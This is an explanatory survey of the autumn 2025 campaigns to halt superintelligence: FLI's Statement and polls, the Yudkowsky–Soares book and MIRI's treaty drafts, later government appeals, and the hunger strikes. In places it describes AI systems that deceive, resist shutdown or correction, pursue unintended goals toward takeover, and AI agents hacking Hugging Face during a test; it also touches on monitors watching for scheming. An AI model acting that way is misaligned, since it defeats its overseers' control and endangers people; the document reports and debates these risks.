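# The Statement on Superintelligence and the autumn 2025 calls to stop superintelligence

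## The Statement on Superintelligence and the months around it

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence public appeal to prohibit the development of AI that outperforms all humans. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, published it on 22 October 2025, and by July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed. In the weeks before, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and protesters had held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both efforts aimed to stop AI companies from racing to build such AI.

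### Terms and organisations

On the Statement's web page, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses human ability across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar. An AGI could do the work of a competent accountant or programmer and still be less capable than the best people in many fields. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

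The choice of term determines when a ban would take effect. A ban on training anything stronger than today's frontier models would bind every leading company immediately, while a ban on superintelligence would bind a company only when it came close to building it, and people disagree widely about how far off that is.

FLI, founded in 2014, works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI, and has published open letters since 2015. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. MIRI's governance team has drafted a model international agreement to halt superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter, one of the hunger strikers, helped found Stop AI, a protest group that seeks a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence.

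### Two texts from 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had called for a halt once before, in a letter of 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *FLI Open Letters* reports 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

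The other text came from the Center for AI Safety, a separate US nonprofit, on 30 May 2023. It is a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had faulted the pause letter for missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He signed the shorter text, which contained no technical detail, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It committed nobody to any particular action, which made it easier to sign.

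The Center for AI Safety wrote in a preface to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took the gravest risks seriously. A view is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that this is known. A hundred researchers may all fear a technology but keep quiet because each thinks the others would find the fear eccentric. A public list of names removes that reason for silence. FLI reused the preface's wording almost exactly in 2025.

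In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz placed the 2025 text between the two earlier ones, as more prescriptive than naming a priority but not a call for an immediate pause. He had declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad it existed. He later thought he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

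### Autumn 2025

Four events fell within about seven weeks:

- **About 1 September:** the hunger strikes began, with the strikers demanding that the companies stop.
- **16 September:** Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone and that governments should forbid it by treaty.
- **22 September:** the Global Call for AI Red Lines opened at the United Nations General Assembly in New York.
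- **22 October:** FLI released the Statement.

The Red Lines call was the broadest of these in subject and the mildest towards the companies. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced its launch, with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. The backers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with means of enforcement. The limits they suggested included bans on putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves without human permission. A company could respect every such limit and still work towards superintelligence, so the call is related to the efforts to stop the race but is not one of them.

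The text of the Statement was probably not a response to the strikes or the book, although both came before its release. Within days of the release, a campaigner who gathered signatures among AI safety researchers wrote of having circulated the text in secret for months, and believed that some of the major signatories had already agreed by the time the text arrived. Even if that meant only two months, the text was circulating in late August, before the first strike and the book. This is one person's account, and the publicity around the book may still have helped the Statement find an audience.

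### The prohibition and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* opens with a paragraph of context, which acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" and then lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. The sentence that people sign comes after this paragraph and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

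The prohibition lifts only if scientists agree that they could control a superintelligence and the public accepts building one. Neither condition is enough alone. The Statement also sets no end date, whereas the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, after which a lab could have resumed having learned nothing. Under the Statement, the burden of proof stays with whoever wants to build superintelligence, however much time passes.

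FLI's statement sets no threshold for a "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether these had been reached or which government would impose the ban. Critics soon objected to these omissions, while defenders replied that common knowledge has to come before detailed policy. Even the signatories described the proposal differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to square with the word "prohibition", but it makes sense if one expects the scientific problem to be solved eventually. A signatory who thinks that nobody will ever be able to show that a superintelligence is safe has endorsed something much closer to a permanent ban.

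The web page and the press release differ on what the prohibition would cover. The web page's wording is "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (The release is from October 2025, but FLI's page for it now shows a date in March 2026.) A system that beat every living person at two-thirds of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would count as superintelligence only under the release's definition. The web page sets the higher bar, and its wording is the better guide to what people endorsed because it is what they signed.

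The Statement's proposed prohibition would not cover ordinary AI development. FLI presented it as compatible with rapid work on controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. thezvi read it just as narrowly, as saying that a company should not take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He added that the Statement's loudest opponents mostly expect no superintelligence for some years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect the industry in the meantime.

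### Who signed

The headlines focused on signatories one would not expect to see together. They included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Among religious figures, the signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, as did the actor Stephen Fry, the musicians will.i.am and Kate Bush, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

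The scientists' signatures matter more to the first condition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, both signed, as did Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. FLI counted five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of October, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of those companies did not sign. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 sentence, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that the signatories were the broadest group to have backed any open letter on AI safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited the signature of Moore, an early Trump supporter, as evidence of strong concern on the religious right, and contrasted that concern with the White House's dismissal of talk of existential risk. Transformer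 disclosed that its publisher receives money from FLI.

The number of signatures rose quickly, then nearly stopped growing. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, citing the Financial Times, reported that more than 800 public figures had signed when the news broke. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was announcing over 15,000 signatures. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 a few days later, already more than the pause letter had gathered in total. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gave the figure at the end of October as "almost 65,000", although its headline said "over". On 26 July 2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The count had grown by about 6,400 in nine months, and if FLI added the Ekō signatures during that time, they make up most of the increase.

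The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a higher count of 134,015 signatures in a list of open letters on its main website. This total may include signatures from other partner campaigns. The same list dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, but it was released on 22 October, the day Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared. Until FLI explains the difference between the counts, 71,390 is the safer figure.

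### The poll behind the second condition

FLI released a survey alongside the Statement to show that superintelligence lacked public buy-in. Bryson Gillette, a US consultancy, questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, weighted the sample to the national population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) led with three results. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Seventy-three per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, with 12% against. Only 5% backed what FLI called the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

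Few people have a settled opinion on superhuman AI, so the preamble to survey questions about it matters. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The mention of weeks may have alarmed some people, but the description gave both sides, and majorities later rated the benefits as good reasons to build the technology.

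The 64% combines the 30% who said that superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The first group wants more than the Statement asks for, while the second group's position is close to the Statement's scientific condition. FLI's press release made that position sound slightly closer by describing it as a wish for "scientific agreement". In answer to a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe, so the two results are easy to confuse.

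FLI's president at the time, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, went further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible" from 100, which is a weak inference. Besides the 64%, Bryson Gillette classed 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", meaning that they wanted superhuman AI developed either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Subtracting the 5% from the "bought in" group leaves about 11% who were content with normal business processes, which in this industry amount to a race. Tegmark's 95% includes these people, the ambiguous group and the remaining 4% or so, who presumably had no view.

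The same survey also asked about approaches to AI development one by one, and 39% of the people who knew least about current AI supported "unrestricted development". That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to about 6% of adults, which is more than Tegmark's remainder. Support reached 52% among people who work in AI and machine learning. These answers are weak evidence of firm preferences, since respondents could back several approaches at once and most groups favoured heavy regulation too, but they are hard to reconcile with near-unanimity. The poll supports the more modest claim that a large majority of American adults, nearly two-thirds, opposed building superhuman AI under the conditions of 2025.

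FLI also stressed that opposition rises with knowledge. Of those who scored high on a quiz about current AI abilities, 72% did not support superhuman AI, against 49% of those who scored low. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. A high score therefore partly measures familiarity with the findings that worry people most, so high scorers would probably be warier.

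### What FLI built on it in 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent the following year making the demand part of a wider programme. In February 2026 it began Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation, and in March it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles in five parts. A copy from FLI is headed "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026". Much of the Declaration covers subjects the Statement did not mention: child safety, monopolies, privacy, legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

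The Declaration repeats the Statement's demand in a clause headed "No Superintelligence Race", with the same two conditions and one small change. The Statement requires consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", while the Declaration requires consensus that it "can" be. Read strictly, the newer wording is easier to satisfy, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without trusting any particular company to use it. Nothing suggests that FLI meant to soften the demand.

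By 5 December 2026 the Declaration had 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. Bengio, Bannon and Rice signed again, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, is listed near the top. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles but issued its own statement because it wanted workers to have a say in how employers adopt AI. The Declaration had far fewer individual signatories than the October 2025 statement, but many more institutions that can lobby.

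A second survey, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), accompanied the Declaration. On 19 and 20 February, 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Eighty per cent chose human control with strong oversight, while 10% chose the alternative of fast, lightly regulated AI. The share in favour of speed was twice the 5% on which Tegmark had relied, but the sample and questions differ from those of 2025, so the two polls do not show a trend.

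FLI's demands had become much more specific by September 2026, when AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), FLI's president and chief executive, wrote that every country should license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, and bar any company that fails basic safety requirements from its market. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, singling out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. A regulator can look for that inside a company today without first defining superintelligence.

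## The international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares called for

The Statement would prohibit only superintelligence itself. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also halt the research and large training runs leading towards it, in every country. The drafts that accompanied and followed the book set the limit below the level of models that companies had already released.

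### The argument of the book

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can read it. To make a language model, engineers set up billions of numbers and let an automatic process adjust them for months until the model performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is "grown, not crafted". According to Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, they compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

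Training also gives an AI goals, in the limited sense that it behaves as though it wants something. The chess engine Stockfish protects its queen and lays traps as though it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of any AI that companies train to succeed at difficult tasks. But training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, and those humans came to crave ice cream and Doritos. A company that rewards its AI for being helpful may likewise get an AI with some other goal that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training.

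Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a goal would be fatal in a superintelligence. The system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. They compare a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Machines could think thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves in minutes and use science that nobody yet understands.

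Engineers usually fail a few times before they make a dangerous technology safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody would get a second try with superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it. They don't consider tests on weaker models sufficient, because an AI that cannot kill its testers operates under different conditions from one that can. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

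Yudkowsky and Soares called for a treaty because they believe superintelligence would be deadly however cautious the company that built it. A company that stopped alone would save nobody if its competitors carried on, and the same applies to countries. In late 2025 MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The team thinks that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, could take decades to solve, and that only a worldwide halt would last that long.

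### Limits on training and chips

The book's website has a first version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a warning that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. MIRI's governance team published a revised model agreement in November 2025. Both drafts have the same numerical limits, which the drafters call best guesses.

The limits are set in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total in a training run is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. The drafters would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

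| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of any control |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed after review, under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Both drafts define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the drafts include a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to count computing operations but does not have to prove intent.

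A second rule would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep the hardware in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

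The hardware rule makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A developer who stayed below the hardware limit to avoid inspection would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, and two years to reach the training ban at 10²⁴.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, illustrates how the rules would work. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, so the agreement would forbid training such a model from scratch. Sixteen H100s would take six years to train it. To finish in two months, a company would need around 1,200 of them running at half their peak speed, and the agreement would allow a cluster of that size only in a monitored facility.

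Anyone could keep using the existing DeepSeek-V3, because its developer has published the model and the copies could not be recalled. A hospital group that wanted to adapt it with another 5 × 10²² FLOP would need permission. Under the model agreement, it would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing required, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. Under the draft on the book's website, the project would be approved if the international agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the project would be illegal without a special exemption, which both drafts allow for medical technology and self-driving cars.

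### Research, inspection and force

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable AI with less computing, so a cap on training alone would weaken every year. Both drafts therefore restrict research as well. The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods, training spread across scattered or consumer computers, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Governments would ban the most dangerous of this research, including teaching, funding or publishing it, and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a ban is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. The draft treaty would let inspectors interview such people and track where they work and live, a heavy intrusion on those who have broken no rule.

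The drafters assume that the United States and China would not trust each other's claims. Under the model agreement, those two countries are the only members of the first executive council. Each has a veto and checks compliance for itself. In the earlier draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states formed a council of 15, which decided most matters by majority. The revision gives control to the two countries that any agreement would need in order to work, and it leaves all other member countries with much less say.

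Inspectors could check whether operators of declared facilities had described their work truthfully by using cameras, measuring power consumption, and rerunning declared work. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Outside the declared facilities, the treaty would rely on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Under the draft on the website, a majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

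Under the draft treaty, non-members would get no AI chips, and members could impose sanctions on any that worked towards superintelligence. As a last resort, the treaty authorises "protective actions" such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member taking such action would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended, and take no territory. The other members promise not to treat such a strike as aggression. That promise would not bind non-members, which are likely targets, and the treaty would not prevent a nuclear-armed non-member from going to war over a strike on its data centres.

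A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long track record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. These conditions resemble the Statement's scientific condition but are more detailed. They include no separate test of public consent, although the team expects leaders to also want answers on unemployment and concentrated power.

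### Political will and cheaper training

The drafters acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement, writing that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building between governments.

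The second caveat is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, threefold each year by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold for the ban after one year, and after a little more than five years anyone could train it without permission. Single inventions can lower the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

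Later evidence makes the problem look worse. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 would fall outside the ban in seven months and outside all monitoring in just over three years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the recent growth in models' capabilities had come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

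Kaplan's ceiling is still a hundred times the treaty's limit, so the ban would probably have caught most of those models. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so restricting access to chips would slow the search for better algorithms too. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took, which strengthens the case for on-site inspectors. These figures suggest that a cap on training would by itself delay superintelligence by a few years. A longer halt would depend on the research ban, the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check.

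### Objections to the case and to the treaty

Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, beginning with how hard alignment is. Their comparison with evolution leaves out the engineers, who, unlike evolution, can pause training, test a model and change course. AI might also help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are both useful enough to help and safe. The MIRI team makes a more modest version of the reply, which is easier to defend. They accept that the plan might work, but argue that nobody has grounds to be confident enough to risk everyone's life on it.

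Kraus also asks whether a hostile AI would win. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make this harder, and simpler AI systems could watch it for signs of scheming. By then, billions of other capable AI agents might exist, with their own reasons to resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so they might side with one another against people. That answer assumes alignment is as hard as they think, so it adds little for a reader who doubts that.

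Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as it finishes training. Its makers do no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus calls this implausible and expects visible harm to cause alarm and then action. By the end of 2026, events had partly supported both sides. People were plainly paying attention to the danger. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre reported. But governments issued declarations and did not halt development, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

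A treaty could make sense even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong on all three questions. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, and Kraus accepts that even a small chance is arguably too high. But the size of the risk affects the choice of remedy. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction can accept military strikes on data centres as the lesser danger. At 10%, one has to compare the treaty with milder measures that might remove much of the risk without the danger of war. Kraus thinks such measures could be valuable.

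Other critics say the treaty is too weak because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that abandoned the treaty could use them at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. The MIRI team acknowledges this danger but calls keeping the chips a compromise that preserves the use of existing AI. It relies on strong verification and on members' readiness to act.

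Others consider the treaty unattainable. The drafters reply that leaders will act once they understand the danger, but that prediction is so far untested. They also point to past arms control, above all the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. It shows that states will sign such a treaty and accept inspectors, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons regardless. The world survived those failures, but on the drafters' own reasoning it would not survive a single one with superintelligence.

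Another worry is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues grant that officials could abuse it, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that did obey its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

### How far governments had moved by December 2026

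At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But none of the three main international appeals that autumn would have stopped a training run.

The first was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. It has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, though FLI counted 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the United States and China did not. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crossed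 certain thresholds of capability. MIRI's agreement would make crossing a threshold illegal.

A week later, Brakel (2026) gave FLI's response in *We must pressure AI companies*. He called the proposed institution, and an offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to admit on-site inspectors, "excellent first steps", and warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. He also urged investment in hardware that can verify how chips are used, which MIRI's agreement needs, so that China and the United States could one day make a deal.

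The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. Six governments and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, and lists nine companies rather than ten. It also adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want immediate results.

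OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. Of the autumn's texts, this promise came closest to a halt, but it does not specify what would oblige a company to use the mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

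On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Unlike the other two texts, his appeal was addressed to every country and set a deadline. It did not propose a cap on training or a penalty for states that refuse to take part.

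The United States is the largest obstacle to anything stronger. In September, President Trump rejected international governance of AI and brought together executives who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

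## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two AI companies. They appealed to the companies themselves, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to end the race by treaty. Guido Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop at once, whatever its rivals did. Michaël Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to promise that it would stop if its rivals agreed to stop too. Campaigners repeated Trazzi's request in 2026, and by that autumn the heads of several leading companies were openly discussing a joint slowdown, though not a halt.

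### The three strikes

Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a chair and a chalkboard reading "Hunger Strike Day 1" outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September. The same day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, for a meeting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. The strike lasted 30 days. He had also gone on hunger strike for two weeks in 2022, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. He was acting on his own outside Anthropic, since in August he had left Stop AI, the protest group he helped found, according to Morgan's (2026) profile of him in the magazine UnHerd.

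Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. He had announced it online by 6 September, and he stopped on 11 September on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had flown from Amsterdam to join him, continued, and his strike lasted 16 days in all.

Before he began his own strike, Trazzi defended the choice of Anthropic as the first target, even though it presents itself as the most careful of the leading companies. He thought Anthropic's staff cared about safety and would argue among themselves about a hunger striker outside their office. He also thought Amodei, who had spoken about the dangers more than other company heads, would look inconsistent if he ignored the striker. Trazzi predicted strikes outside other companies, and within days he had started one.

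### Two different demands

In his statement, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", repair the harm already done, do everything they could to end the race to AGI, and make sure the public knew of the danger. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic should stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei should explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter planned to continue his hunger strike until Amodei agreed to meet him.

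This is a demand for a unilateral halt, in which one company stops whether or not its rivals do. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the obvious objection that rivals would carry on. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, later added in an essay that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Reichstadter's second demand, that Anthropic also work on stopping the others, partly meets this objection, but a company that had given up its best products might have little influence over them.

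Trazzi's text makes the same general appeal to stop the race, then a much narrower request. He asked Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, to state publicly that the company would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Remmelt (2025) reproduced the full statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

Press reports blurred the two demands. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused, but Reichstadter's statement contains no such condition. Some other reports said Trazzi was asking DeepMind to stop releasing new models. That would be a much smaller concession, because a company that stopped only its releases could keep training stronger models and using them internally, even to help build their successors.

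### What a conditional promise would cost

Suppose there are five major AI companies and DeepMind makes the promise. If even one of the other four refuses to stop, DeepMind can carry on as before. If all four agree, DeepMind loses the income it expected from stronger models, but no rival overtakes it. A company that thinks such an agreement is impossible should therefore expect to give up almost nothing by making the promise.

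The promise could still create common knowledge among company heads, who often say in passing that they would slow down if competition allowed. If four of the five formally promised, the fifth would be the visible obstacle, and a government considering a ban would know that most of the industry could accept one. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* noted that Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all expressed some wish for more time, and called their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". One reader replied that people dislike calling for collective action they won't take alone, because it looks hypocritical, and suggested making the condition explicit, as Trazzi's request does.

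The promise would have some drawbacks for a company that made it. Investors might take it seriously, and the company would find it harder to oppose a treaty later. It would also be easy to evade. Trazzi's one-sentence wording did not define a "major" company or say how long the halt should last. It required only that the other companies "agree", with no check that they had stopped. DeepMind could have made the promise and then argued for years that some Chinese developer had not met the condition.

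### The dispute over the tactic

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also wanted the race to end. Mikhail Samin, who took part in online discussions of the strikes, wrote that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had not begun. He thought a hunger strike works when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. In his view, a few outsiders fasting would not get any AI company to grant these demands. He also thought a strike would teach the public little, because people would learn that somebody was very frightened of AI, when they needed to hear that many scientists shared the fear, and why.

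Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. He argued that DeepMind could grant his own demand, given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and that he had not cast Hassabis as a villain. Samin agreed about Reichstadter but still saw little use in the London demand. He thought the other companies would almost certainly not agree to stop unless the US government made them, so DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He suggested asking the companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another participant, also sceptical of hunger strikes, thought Samin had missed the point, because DeepMind might accept a demand that required almost nothing of it, and that would be a publicity victory for the campaign.

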